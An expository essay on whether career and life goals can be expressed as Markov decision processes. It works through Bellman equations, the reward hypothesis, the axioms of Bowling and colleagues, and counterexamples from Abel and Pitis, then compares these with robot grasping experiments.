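# Can a career or a good life be modelled as a Markov decision process?

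## The claim that every goal is a sum of rewards

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choices with partly random outcomes. It specifies the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probabilities of what comes next, and a number, the reward, for every step. Solving an MDP means finding the way of acting that yields the largest total reward on average. Control engineers and operations researchers developed the theory in the 1950s and 1960s, and it now underlies reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Economists, psychologists and neuroscientists also state goals as sums of such numbers, as the computer scientist Richard Sutton observed in *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker* (2022), though they may call the number a payoff,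 a gain or a utility.

Most textbook examples are modest, such as a robot arm, a vat of bacteria or a board game, but some researchers claim that every goal fits this form. If they are right, it also covers choosing a career and leading a good life. Whether they are right depends heavily on what "fits" means, which is easier to judge after seeing a complete model.

### A model with two states

The standard definitions come from Sutton and Andrew Barto's *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). As an example, consider a person without a qualification who decides once a year whether to work or study. The *state* is everything the model records about the present situation, here either "unqualified" or "qualified". An *action* is a choice available in a state. An unqualified person can work or study, but to keep the arithmetic short, a qualified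 person can only work. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state after an action, and the *reward* is the number assigned to that step. The figures below are illustrative. The rewards measure how much a year counts towards whatever the person wants, which need not be money or pleasure.

| State | Action | Next state | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | Work | Unqualified | 1 | 2 |
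| Unqualified | Study | Qualified | 0.5 | −1 |
| Unqualified | Study | Unqualified | 0.5 | −1 |
| Qualified | Work | Qualified | 1 | 5 |

The model also needs a rule for adding up rewards from different years. The *return* is the sum of all rewards from now on, each multiplied by a *discount factor* once for each step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.8, a reward of 5 counts as 5 this year, 4 next year and 3.2 the year after. Without discounting, an endless working life would add up to infinity whether the reward was 5 a year or 2, so the totals would give no reason to prefer either. With discounting, the life at 5 a year comes to 5 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 25.

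A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. This model has two policies that don't choose at random: work every year, or study until qualified and then work. The *value function* of a policy gives the expected return from each state for someone who follows that policy.

Nobody has to add up infinitely many terms to find these values. The return from today equals today's reward plus the discounted return from tomorrow, so the value of a state depends on the values of the states that may follow it. This relation is the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. For the best possible policy it reads:

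v(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × v(s′) ]

Here s is the present state, a is an action, s′ is a possible next state, r is the expected reward, p is the transition probability and γ is the discount factor. The sum runs over all possible next states. The value of a state is the expected reward for the best action plus the discounted average value of the states that action can lead to.

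The qualified person has only one action, so v(qualified) = 5 + 0.8 × v(qualified), which gives 25. For an unqualified person who always works, v(unqualified) = 2 + 0.8 × v(unqualified), which gives 10. For one who studies until qualified:

v(unqualified) = −1 + 0.8 × [0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × v(unqualified)] = 9 + 0.4 × v(unqualified)

The solution is 15, so studying is the better choice. Putting 15 back into the full equation confirms this, because one year of work followed by the best policy is worth 2 + 0.8 × 15 = 14, compared with 15 for a year of study. Comparing the options one year ahead is enough to answer the long-term question because the values already account for everything that may happen later.

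If the discount factor is lowered to 0.5 while the jobs, fees and odds of passing stay the same, the value of the qualified state falls to 10. Working every year is then worth 4 and studying until qualified only 2, so the better choice changes from studying to working. The change happens at a discount factor of exactly two thirds.

Adding the same amount to every reward, however, doesn't change which policy is better here. With 10 more per year and the discount factor back at 0.8, both policies gain 10 ÷ 0.2 = 50, and studying still leads by 65 to 60. The zero point of the reward scale is therefore arbitrary in a task that never ends. If a task does end and the actions affect how long it lasts, an added constant can change which policy is better, because every extra step brings in the extra amount.

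### What the modeller decides

In the table, a year of study succeeds half the time, whatever has happened before. This is the *Markov property*, which means that once the present state and action are known, the past doesn't help predict what comes next. But a real student who has failed twice may have a much poorer chance at the third attempt, and in that case the state "unqualified" doesn't hold enough information to predict the result.

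The remedy is to split the state into "never failed", "failed once" and "failed twice". Sutton and Barto treat the Markov property as a restriction on the state, not on the process being modelled. The state must include everything in the past that makes a difference to the future. The same applies to rewards. A *Markov reward* depends only on the latest step, not on the *history*, the full sequence of what the person has observed and done. If a qualification means more to someone who struggled for it, the state has to include the struggle. Adding facts about the past is called *state augmentation*, and it weakens the objection that Markov models leave out a life's history. However, adding ten yes-or-no facts multiplies the number of states by 1,024, and adding twenty multiplies it by more than a million.

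The modeller also chooses the length of a step. Steps can be fractions of a second or decision stages years apart, and a modeller can even treat a whole degree course as one action (temporal abstraction). Changing the step length also means changing the model's numbers. Someone who rebuilt the example in half-years would need a discount factor of about 0.894 per step to keep the yearly figure at 0.8.

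A less obvious decision is where the person ends and the environment begins. Sutton and Barto count anything the agent (the decision maker) cannot change at will as part of the environment. For a human being, this includes the muscles and skeleton. It also includes the reward, because the reward defines the task, and an agent free to rewrite it would have no task left. This makes sense for a robot, whose engineers decide what counts as success. Applied to a person, it means that people do not choose their ultimate goals.

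### From motor voltages to graduate school

Sutton and Barto mention careers only once in their textbook, when they write that actions can be low-level controls, such as the voltages applied to a robot arm's motors, or high-level decisions, such as whether to have lunch or go to graduate school. For the robot arm, they also specify the states, which are the latest joint angles and velocities, and the reward, which is +1 for each object picked up and placed, with a small penalty for jerky movement. They don't do the same for graduate school. Their remark correctly shows that the definition of an action allows life-scale decisions, but the states and rewards, which are the hard part, still have to be specified.

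Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis* in 2004. It holds that every goal or purpose "can be well thought of" as making the "cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", the reward, as large as possible on average. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, credit the idea to both Sutton and the computer scientist Michael Littman.

Almost every phrase in the hypothesis needs interpreting, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) takes each in turn. It defines a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between gambles over histories. A "scalar" signal is one number per step, however many things the person cares about. A "cumulative sum" can be a plain total, a discounted total or a long-run average, and the discount factor can vary from one step to the next. A goal is "well thought of" in these terms if ranking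 policies by expected sum gives the same order as ranking them by how well they serve the goal.

They also ask whose goal it is. The preferences may belong to the agent itself or to a designer who sends the agent rewards as instructions. Abel and colleagues call the designer Alice and the learner Bob. A person choosing a career is both designer and learner.

Sutton argues that a sum of rewards is more general than a target to reach. A target cannot express a maintenance goal, such as staying healthy, which has no end point. It also does not specify how to trade speed against certainty. The target "become a doctor" leaves open whether to prefer a quick route that often fails or a slow one that rarely does, whereas rewards and a discount factor determine the choice.

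Not everyone in the field accepts the hypothesis. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it among three assumptions that researchers should relax. Sutton and Barto themselves caution that the framework may not usefully represent every problem of learning to make decisions, and they set readers the exercise of looking for exceptions.

People often confuse this thesis with a second one that has a similar name. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, 2021) proposes that the abilities that make up intelligence, such as perception, language and planning, all arise in the service of maximising reward. A squirrel that minimises hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead thieves. In the paper's boldest example, a machine earns +1 for every round pebble it collects. To do very well, it might have to understand tides, persuade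 people to help, invent quarrying tools and found a company. The paper also conjectures that a powerful enough learner in a rich enough environment would acquire such abilities by trial and error, but doesn't guarantee how fast. Its main evidence is AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go with no reward except +1 for a win and −1 for a loss at the end of the game.

Silver and colleagues distinguish this thesis from the reward hypothesis and call it "much stronger" than the observation that one can always write a reward to induce a given behaviour. Either thesis could be true without the other. Rewards might be able to express every human goal even if trial and error never found out how to achieve most of them. And if the pebble collector became brilliant, that would not be evidence that anyone can write down what a particular person wants from the next forty years. The reward hypothesis is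 the thesis that matters for careers and good lives.

### Representation, description and guidance

Even the reward hypothesis admits three readings, and an objection that is fatal to one can leave the others untouched.

On the *representation reading*, for any goal there are rewards whose expected sum ranks ways of acting as the goal does. This idea is familiar from decision theory, the study of rational choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a set of preferences "can be represented as maximising utility" when some assignment of numbers always gives the preferred option the higher number. If someone would rather visit Cardiff than Bangkok, and Bangkok than Amsterdam, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent those preferences, and so do 100, 7 and 0. Abel and Ho (2026) apply this idea to rewards in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. They argue that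 a reward of 7 is a piece of notation that gets its meaning only from the preferences over behaviour it helps to express.

This reading claims little about psychology, but it fails if some reasonable goal cannot be expressed as a sum of rewards. The relevant objections are that a person may be unable to rank two lives, that the order of events may matter as well as the total, or that no amount of one good may make up for the lack of another. Defenders can answer by adding information to the state or by denying that the preference is rational, and a few axioms give the exact conditions under which preferences can be expressed as a sum of rewards. Whether a person can fail to rank two lives also depends on what a preference is. If it is just a disposition to choose, then everyone who faces two options ranks them, because they pick one. Most philosophers take it to be a judgement that one option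 is better, and a person can enrol in a law course without having judged that it is better than the alternative.

The *descriptive reading* is the psychological claim that people do in fact pursue a reward. It does not follow from the representation reading. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Decision Theory* acknowledge that numbers derived from someone's preferences need not match that person's actual beliefs and desires, but suggest that a match is often the best explanation. The descriptive reading also does not mean that people chase pleasure. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, a report of a 2023 discussion between Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas, gives the example of an athlete who endures painful training for a later achievement. Sutton and Haas disagreed, however, about exactly how reward and pleasure are related.

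*Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that people readily attach value to outcomes that are new to them and learn from them, though often inefficiently. Its examples of goals range from completing a crossword to achieving a career ambition. In *Subjective functions*, the psychologist Samuel Gershman (2025) goes further and argues that people make up their own objectives rather than receive them. An agent that simply maximised value would stay at the rewarded end of a maze for ever or keep repeating the winning route, whereas people lose interest and look for another maze. In a gambling study he cites, players' moment-to-moment sense of well-being followed how recent results compared with what they had expected.

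If Gershman is right, the textbook assumption that reward is fixed from outside describes people poorly. But he points out that his model, in which an agent picks its goals, can be rewritten as an ordinary MDP with a larger state. His argument therefore counts against the simple form of the descriptive reading, but not against the representation reading.

The last reading is the *guidance reading*, that writing a decision as an MDP helps the person who has to make it. A theory of rational choice does not automatically offer this help. According to the encyclopedia.com entry *Decision Theory*, expected utility is a standard for assessing choices, not a procedure for reaching them, and rational people need only act as if they maximised it. The objections that bear on guidance are practical. Solving the Bellman equation exactly requires accurate probabilities, enough computing power and a state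 with the Markov property, and Sutton and Barto say that these three are rarely all available. Backgammon has known odds and a state with the Markov property, but it has about 10²⁰ positions, so solving it exactly would have taken thousands of years on the computers of their day.

A school-leaver has a different difficulty, because somebody has to supply the probability of 0.5 and the reward of 5. The probability might come from pass rates. The reward is harder to supply because the theorems behind the representation reading derive rewards from preferences. A person who wants advice because she does not know which life she prefers has no settled preferences, so a proof that suitable rewards exist will not help her find them.

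Approximate answers can still be useful. Sutton and Barto mention a backgammon program that played exceptionally well even though it may have misjudged a large share of all possible positions, because those positions rarely came up in games against experts. A crude model can also help a person see what her decision depends on. In the example of work and study, if she accepts the rewards and the odds, she only needs to know whether her discount factor is above two thirds, not its exact value.

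## The conditions a goal must meet to be a sum of rewards

Whether the representation reading holds depends on which goals rewards can express. Bowling and colleagues proved that rewards for single steps can express a goal if and only if the goal satisfies five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty. The fifth concerns time, and some ordinary goals violate it.

### Goals as rankings of histories

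A goal ranks histories, which can be whole careers, such as "school, law course, six years at a firm". A lottery is a gamble over histories. For example, it might give that career a probability of 0.7 and "school, law course, failed exam, teaching" a probability of 0.3. People choose between lotteries rather than histories, because a policy only makes some histories more likely than others.

Comparing policies for a life with no fixed end requires an extra rule. Bowling and colleagues treat one policy as at least as good as another if, from some point onwards, its lottery over histories always ranks at least as high. In the example of work and study, with a discount factor of 0.8, someone who works every year has the higher expected return for the first four years. From the fifth year on, someone who studies until qualified does, so studying is the better policy.

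The person ranks histories without reference to the environment, which only limits which of them are open to her. She can therefore take the same goal from one job market to another, but she also has to rank histories that could never occur. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, objected to a similar demand in older theories of choice over time. A chess player has no reason to evaluate a game in which White moves the same pawn to the same square three times in a row.

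### Four axioms and a reward for the whole history

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out the first four axioms in the 1940s. Below, A ≽ B means that the person finds lottery A at least as good as lottery B, and A ∼ B means that she is indifferent between them. The expression pA + (1 − p)C stands for a lottery that leads to A with probability p and otherwise to C.

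| Axiom | Condition for all lotteries A, B and C |
|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both |
| Transitivity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C |
| Independence | A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for every p between 0 and 1 |
| Continuity | If A ≽ B ≽ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B for some p |

Completeness requires that a person can compare any two options, such as law and music, though she may be indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out circular preferences. Under independence, someone who prefers law to teaching also prefers a coin toss between law and unemployment to the same coin toss between teaching and unemployment, however the coin is weighted. Under continuity, if someone ranks medicine above teaching and teaching above unemployment, some gamble between medicine and unemployment is exactly as good to her as a safe teaching post. Goals with strict minimum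 standards can violate independence and continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that without continuity, a goal may need a list of rewards in order of priority instead of a single reward.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when one can give every history a number u, its utility, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The utilities are unique except for the choice of zero point and unit.

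This is already enough to make the reward hypothesis true, provided that a reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. Let h be the history up to now, t the next step, and h·t the history with that step added at the end. The reward for the step is then the change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

If a life has a utility of 30 so far and 34 after one more year, the reward for that year is 4. When the rewards for a whole life are added up, the intermediate utilities cancel, because the utility at the end of each year is also the utility at the start of the next. If the empty history has a utility of zero, the plain sum of the rewards equals the utility of the whole life. Ranking lives, and lotteries over lives, by these rewards therefore gives exactly the person's own ranking.

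Bowling and colleagues call this version of the hypothesis trivial. Nobody can state the reward for a year without first knowing the utility of the entire life up to that year, so the rewards add no information to the utilities. An MDP is attractive because it builds the value of a long life from a few yearly rewards. The model of work and study needs only three, for lives of any length. Under this version of the hypothesis, a person who makes one yes-or-no choice a year has more than a trillion possible histories after forty years, and each may need its own utility.

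Haskell (2026) describes the same difficulty in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*. If preferences may depend on the past without restriction, the state grows with the length of the plan, and the problem becomes increasingly hard to solve step by step. An agent with limited memory may not even be able to compute a reward that depends on the past in this way. Abel and colleagues left history-based rewards out of their analysis partly because they doubted that a learner could handle them.

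The result has some content, because the four axioms exclude some goals. But it shows only that the person maximises expected utility over whole lives, and saying that her goal is also a sum over time adds nothing to this.

### The fifth axiom

A substantial version of the hypothesis needs Markov rewards. For this, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom about putting a step in front of a history. Write t·A for lottery A with step t placed before it. The axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, holds if each step t has a discount factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries A and B:

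[1 / (1 + γ(t))] (t·A) + [γ(t) / (1 + γ(t))] B ∼ [1 / (1 + γ(t))] (t·B) + [γ(t) / (1 + γ(t))] A

The formula depends on comparing the strengths of preferences using only lotteries. Suppose medicine beats teaching by as much as law beats office work. Then a fair coin toss between medicine and office work is as good as one between teaching and law. Lotteries with unequal odds can express that one gap is, say, 0.8 times as large as another. The axiom uses such lotteries to state that after step t, the gap between A and B is γ(t) times what it would have been without that step.

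Let t be a year spent caring for a sick parent, A a career in medicine and B a career in teaching, with γ(t) = 0.8. The odds are then 5/9 and 4/9, and the person faces two lottery tickets:

- a 5/9 chance of the year of care followed by medicine, and a 4/9 chance of teaching straight away
- a 5/9 chance of the year of care followed by teaching, and a 4/9 chance of medicine straight away

If she prefers medicine, one ticket offers a better chance of it and the other offers it without delay. Under the axiom these advantages cancel out, since 5/9 × 0.8 = 4/9. Both tickets include the year of care with the same probability, so the year can make her prefer one ticket only if it changes how the two careers compare. She might find far more meaning in medicine after nursing her father, or she might never want to enter a hospital again. In either case her preferences would violate the axiom.

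Leaving aside the limits on the size of γ, Bowling and colleagues prove that the fifth axiom, given the other four, is equivalent to a condition from earlier work called memorylessness, meaning that A ≽ B exactly when t·A ≽ t·B. Under this condition, what the person does this year doesn't change how she ranks the possible futures from next year onwards, or gambles over them.

The *Markov reward theorem* follows. Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are rewards r(t) and discount factors γ(t) such that the person ranks lotteries by expected utility and, for every step t and history h:

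u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Most of the proof takes a few lines. Let the utility of the empty history be zero, and let r(t) be the utility of the history containing only step t. When A is h and B is the empty history, the two sides of the fifth axiom must have equal expected utility, and multiplying both by 1 + γ(t) gives the equation. The converse follows by a similar rearrangement. Because the theorem holds in both directions, no Markov rewards can express the goal of a person who violates even one axiom, at least while the steps are described the same way.

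The equation has the same structure as the Bellman equation, except that different steps can have different discount factors. Three steps in a row are worth r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃). The preferences determine these factors, and therefore how much each reward counts in the sum. A modeller who wants one fixed discount factor, as in most textbook MDPs, needs a stronger fifth axiom, such as the one in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025).

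The preferences also determine the rewards, except for the unit they are measured in. Adding a constant to every reward would change the ranking, because the person compares histories of different lengths.

Critics often object that people break such axioms all the time, as many psychology experiments have shown. Bowling and colleagues answer that having a goal is different from pursuing it consistently, and that their theorem concerns goals that someone can state rationally. This answer deals with slips that a person would correct on reflection, but not with a goal that violates an axiom and still seems sensible after reflection.

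### City and country

Suppose someone has two years to plan and wants to spend them in two different places. City then country suits her as well as country then city, and she likes both much better than staying put. If the state records only which year it is, there are four rewards, one for each place in each year, and the plans have these values:

V(city, country) = r₁(city) + γ r₂(country)

V(country, city) = r₁(country) + γ r₂(city)

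V(city, city) = r₁(city) + γ r₂(city)

V(country, country) = r₁(country) + γ r₂(country)

The two mixed plans together use each of the four rewards once, and so do the two uniform plans. Whatever the rewards are, therefore:

V(city, country) + V(country, city) = V(city, city) + V(country, country)

If both mixed plans ranked above both uniform ones, the left side would be larger than the right, so no additive model can produce her ranking. Suppose she values each mixed plan at 10 and each uniform plan at 4. The least-squares additive fit gives all four plans a value of 7, so it can't help her choose between them. A reward that depends on the whole history can reproduce her values by giving 2 for the first year in either place, then 8 for moving or 2 for staying.

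Bowling and colleagues let the discount factor depend on the step, so it could differ between a first year in the city and a first year in the country. The two sums would no longer have to be equal, but a sum of rewards still couldn't produce her ranking. Preferring the country after a year in the city requires r₂(country) to be larger than r₂(city), and preferring the city after a year in the country requires the reverse. Only a negative discount factor would allow both preferences, and the axiom excludes it.

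Even a weaker wish can fail to be a sum of rewards. Suppose her parents live in the country and she wants to spend at least one of the two years near them, but doesn't care which year or whether it is both. Three plans are then equally good and one is bad. By the same identity, if the three good plans have equal values, the bad one has that value too. A reward of 1 for each year in the country puts the bad plan last, but it also ranks two years there above one, although she has no such preference.

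The city-and-country example is a version of a counterexample by Abel and colleagues. Their environment has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that choose a different action in each state. Any rewards that make both policies optimal also make it optimal to choose the same action in both states. Bowling and colleagues call this type *entailment*, because whether an action is desirable depends on what the agent does in other states. Another example is a walker on a grid who may go in any direction but should always go in the same one.

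Abel and colleagues consider three ways for a designer to specify a task: as a set of acceptable policies, as a partial ranking of policies, or as a partial ranking of histories of a given length. They prove that each kind includes at least one task that, in some environment, no Markov reward function can express. The two-state example proves this for all three kinds, and changing its transition probabilities or discount factor doesn't make the tasks expressible.

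In an environment with a single state, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others expresses any set of acceptable policies. Abel and Ho therefore overstate the result when they write, in a recent informal restatement, that every finite environment has an inexpressible set.

Abel and colleagues tested how common this problem is by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every condition, rewards could not express some of the sets. They could express fewer sets when the policies within each set differed more from one another. The sets were not a sample of human goals, so the exact shares are weak evidence about careers. But the trend suggests that a goal is more likely to be inexpressible if it accepts either of two very different plans but nothing in between.

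"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" also found that even an expressible task may need different rewards in different environments, with no single reward function that works in all of them. For such a task, the designer must know which environment the learner will be in before choosing the rewards. Goals that satisfy the five axioms don't have this problem, because a single reward function ranks every lottery over histories, whichever environment produces it.

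Economists face the same restriction when they model lifetime consumption as a discounted sum. According to the textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024), the expected value of such a sum depends only on the odds for each period taken separately, not on how outcomes in different periods are correlated. For example, one coin toss might decide between two years in the city and two in the country, while another gives one year in each and decides only the order. Both give an even chance of the city in each year, so an additive model has to value them equally.

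People don't seem to choose as the additive model predicts. In *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, Rohde and Yu (2022) offered subjects lotteries with outcomes at several dates and found that, on average, subjects disliked positive correlation between outcomes at different dates. According to the textbook, experimental and observational data have contradicted the additive model in many settings. This evidence bears mainly on the descriptive reading, but it also makes it harder to dismiss every violation as a mistake, because wanting a good year to make up for a bad one isn't obviously irrational.

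The usual fix is to add last year's place to the state. Haskell generalises this by working out the smallest memory that a person's preferences require.

### Preferences about situations that never arise

Abel and colleagues give another two-state counterexample, which Bowling and colleagues call the *steady-state* type. The agent starts in the left-hand state, and the designer wants it to take an action that keeps it there for ever. The designer also wants it to take a particular action in the right-hand state, which it will never reach. A policy that differs only in taking the wrong action in the right-hand state leads to the same experience and return, so no reward can distinguish it from the policy the designer wants.

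A human equivalent would be a village doctor who will never leave her practice but wants to be someone who would refuse bribes if she were a government minister. Bowling and colleagues reply that the two policies produce identical lotteries over histories, so they are equally good under their definition. Pitis has an axiom with the same effect. Bowling and colleagues define goals by outcomes because, if a goal were simply a list of what to do in each state, pursuing it would mean following the list, and there would be little left for intelligence to work out.

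This reply is convincing for robots. For a good life, it assumes that goals concern only what a person experiences, which is open to question because people can also care about their character. The framework can accommodate the doctor's wish if her resolve shows up somewhere in her experience, for instance in how she thinks about the news, because the two histories then differ. If her resolve doesn't show up there, the framework doesn't count her wish as part of a goal.

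### The cliff path

Someone can also rank futures in the same way whatever has happened before and still have preferences that an ordinary MDP can't express. Pitis's example is a walker who goes along the side of a cliff for ever. There are three parallel paths, and the walker can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Pitis assigns these utilities:

| Start | Plan | Utility |
|---|---|---|
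| Low path | Stay for ever | 100 |
| Middle path | Stay for ever | 0 |
| Middle path | Jump to the low path at once | 80 |
| Middle path | Stay for one step, then jump | 70 |
| High path | Stay for ever | 50 |
| High path | Jump to the middle at once, then to the low path | 70 |
| High path | Stay for one step, then jump twice | 60 |

Nothing here looks irrational. The middle path, like some jobs, is a poor place to spend a lifetime but a reasonable stop on the way down.

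Now suppose the discount factor is always 0.9. Staying on the middle path for one step before jumping is worth 70, and the plan that follows that step is worth 80, so the step's reward must be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2. By the same reasoning, the reward for a step along the high path is 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3. Staying forever is then worth −20 on the middle path and −30 on the high path. The correct values are 0 and 50, so the model gets both wrong and reverses their order.

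No other fixed discount factor works. The first step of delay lowers the value by 10 on either path, from 80 to 70 on the middle path and from 70 to 60 on the high path. With a fixed factor γ, each further step of delay lowers the value by γ times as much as the one before, so waiting for ever lowers it by 10 ÷ (1 − γ) on both paths. The middle path is therefore worth 10 more than the high path whatever γ is, although by the walker's utilities it should be worth 50 less.

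Pitis's solution is to let the discount factor depend on the state and the action. Let U(s, aΠ) be the utility of taking action a in state s and then following policy Π, and let E stand for the average over possible next states s′:

U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × E[U(s′, Π)]

The following numbers reproduce every utility in the cliff example:

| Step | Reward R | Discount factor Γ |
|---|---|---|
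| Stay on the low path | 10 | 0.9 |
| Jump from middle to low | −10 | 0.9 |
| Stay on the middle path | 0 | 0.875 |
| Jump from high to middle | −2 | 0.9 |
| Stay on the high path | 25 | 0.5 |

On the high path, the penalties for delay now halve at each step and add up to 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20, which lowers the value from 70 to 50. On the middle path, they shrink by only an eighth at each step and add up to 80, which lowers the value from 80 to 0.

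Pitis derives the equation from seven axioms, four of them close to von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Of the other three, one makes actions that the agent never gets to take irrelevant, and another makes the distant future count for less and less. The third, dynamic consistency, requires plans made before a step to agree with preferences after it. Bowling and colleagues give the example of a person who violates this by preferring $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but taking the $100 when day 100 arrives.

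Pitis's discount factor can exceed 1 at some steps, which Bowling and colleagues don't allow. Suppose a walker who tries to stay on the high path slips to the middle with probability 0.5, and Γ for this step is 1.2. If the walker keeps trying to stay, and jumps to the low path after a slip, the utility X satisfies X = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5X + 0.5 × 80), so X = 182.5. The sum of rewards would grow without limit for a walker who never slipped, but the probability of never slipping is zero.

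In partial defence of the ordinary MDP, Pitis also proves that for any fixed discount factor below 1, there are rewards that make the truly best policy optimal and give it the right value. A fixed factor is therefore enough for finding the best policy, but it can misrank the others, which matters because people often fail to find or carry out the best one. For example, a walker on the high path may be able to bring herself to jump only once. With a factor of 0.9, the model values staying put at −30 and a single jump at −20, so it ranks the jump higher. By her own utilities, staying is worth 50 and a life on the middle path after one jump is worth −2.

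Researchers still use Pitis's equation. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) starts from it to build a theory of agents that choose partly at random. Other work, such as *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), keeps the discount factor fixed and studies which tasks this excludes.

### Rewards as notation

Since preferences determine the rewards, it should be possible to work out the rewards by asking a person to compare histories, and Bowling and colleagues provide an algorithm for this. For the model of work and study, it needs only seven items: each of the three kinds of year once, each of them twice running, and no year at all. The person sorts these from worst to best. For each item, the algorithm then searches for the break-even lottery between the best and the worst, which gives the item's utility. Comparing the utility of one year with that of two gives the discount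 factor. If a year of study has a utility of −1 and two years −1.8, the second year counts 0.8 times as much as the first.

The procedure assumes the five axioms hold and includes no questions about two different steps in a row. Suppose the woman who wants to live in two places values one year in either place at 2, two years in the same place at 4, and one year in each at 10. The procedure would return a reward of 2 for both places and a discount factor of 1, which would give one year in each a total value of 4 instead of 10. Only a question about the city followed by the country would reveal the error.

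If rewards are only notation for preferences, as Abel and Ho hold, the mistake is in the ranking of plans that the numbers together produce, not in the number 2 itself. Two different sets of rewards can then express the same preferences, if they rank plans the same way.

Their example is a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, rewards herself each day she beats the previous day's time. If slower days carry no penalty, the best policy under these rewards is to alternate between slowing down and speeding up forever, which doesn't prepare her for the race. If the penalty for slowing down equals the reward for the matching improvement, she gains nothing from the cycle. She can then add the daily rewards to her original goal without changing which training plan is best.

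Goals with much the same meaning can differ in how useful they are. Abel and Ho compare "eat out less" with "cook at home more". Both lead to roughly the same behaviour, but the second is easier to plan from, because it is simpler to think of one dish to make than of all the restaurants to avoid.

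## Picking up an object

Some goals easily meet all five conditions. An engineer may want a robot to lift a cube off a table, the sooner the better, without caring how earlier attempts went or which side the gripper came from. A reward of 1 for a successful lift and 0 for every other step expresses this goal, and a discount factor below 1 adds the preference for speed.

### A robot and a cube

The arm in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* uses joint angles and motor voltages, but newer robots often have cameras and take higher-level commands. In *EXPO-FT*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) trained a robot at Stanford on eight tasks, including picking up a cube from a random place on a work surface. The state consists of two camera images, one from the side and one from the robot's wrist, plus the gripper's position and orientation, which replace the joint angles. The actions are velocities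 for the arm and gripper, sent ten times a second. A simple rule gives a reward of 1 when the gripper rises above a set height while partly closed, a sign that it is holding something.

The robot's controller was a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns images and a written instruction into movements. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers guided the arm through ten demonstrations and trained the network to imitate them, after which it lifted the cube in 22 of 30 trials. The robot then practised with reinforcement learning for 14 minutes, or about 8,000 commands, while a person could step in and correct the arm. Afterwards it succeeded in 30 of 30 trials. The improvement is clear, although 30 straight successes are still compatible with a true failure rate of almost 10%. The system also reached 30 out of 30 in follow-up tests without human corrections and in a separate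 test without the pretrained network, but it needed more practice each time.

This task has several advantages that a career lacks. Success is visible within seconds, and a few lines of code could detect it with more than 95% accuracy across the eight tasks. The training settings imply that each attempt lasted about 12 seconds, so 14 minutes allowed roughly 70 attempts. The cube and the arm moved to new starting positions after each one, so a failure had no lasting consequences. The goal stayed the same throughout, and nobody disputes the reward, because anyone watching can see whether the cube has left the table.

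Even when the reward is undisputed, a plan can fail if the transition probabilities are wrong. Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, describe a robot arm that has to reach a light bulb behind a barrier missing from the simulator. In simulation, the arm learns to move straight towards the bulb, which earns the full reward there but fails in reality. They therefore restrict the robot to actions that a network trained on real data could already produce, or small adjustments of those actions. On eight tasks with a multi-fingered hand, including grasping, this raised the average success rate from 37.8% to 89.9%. Someone who plans a career from a mistaken picture of the job market has the same problem, but she has no stock of her own past attempts to keep the plan realistic.

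### Ten steps a second for forty years

Dong and colleagues used a discount factor, γ, of 0.99. The weights of all future steps, 1 + γ + γ² + …, add up to 1 ÷ (1 − γ), which is called the *effective horizon*. For a factor of 0.99 it is 100 steps. The time this covers depends on the length of a step, and at ten steps a second it is ten seconds. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, but their weights soon become tiny. The table compares this factor with a discount of 5% a year.

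| Delay | Steps | Weight at 0.99 per step | Weight at 0.95 per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 100 | 0.37 | almost 1 |
| 1 minute | 600 | 0.002 | almost 1 |
| 1 hour | 36,000 | about 10⁻¹⁵⁷ | almost 1 |
| 1 year | 316 million | practically 0 | 0.95 |
| 40 years | 12.6 billion | practically 0 | 0.13 |

With the robot's discount factor, a planner would ignore everything that happens after the first few minutes of a career. A modeller can choose a factor closer to 1, but discounting by 5% a year at ten steps a second requires a factor only about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ below 1. In the 32-bit number format common in neural networks, that factor rounds to 1.

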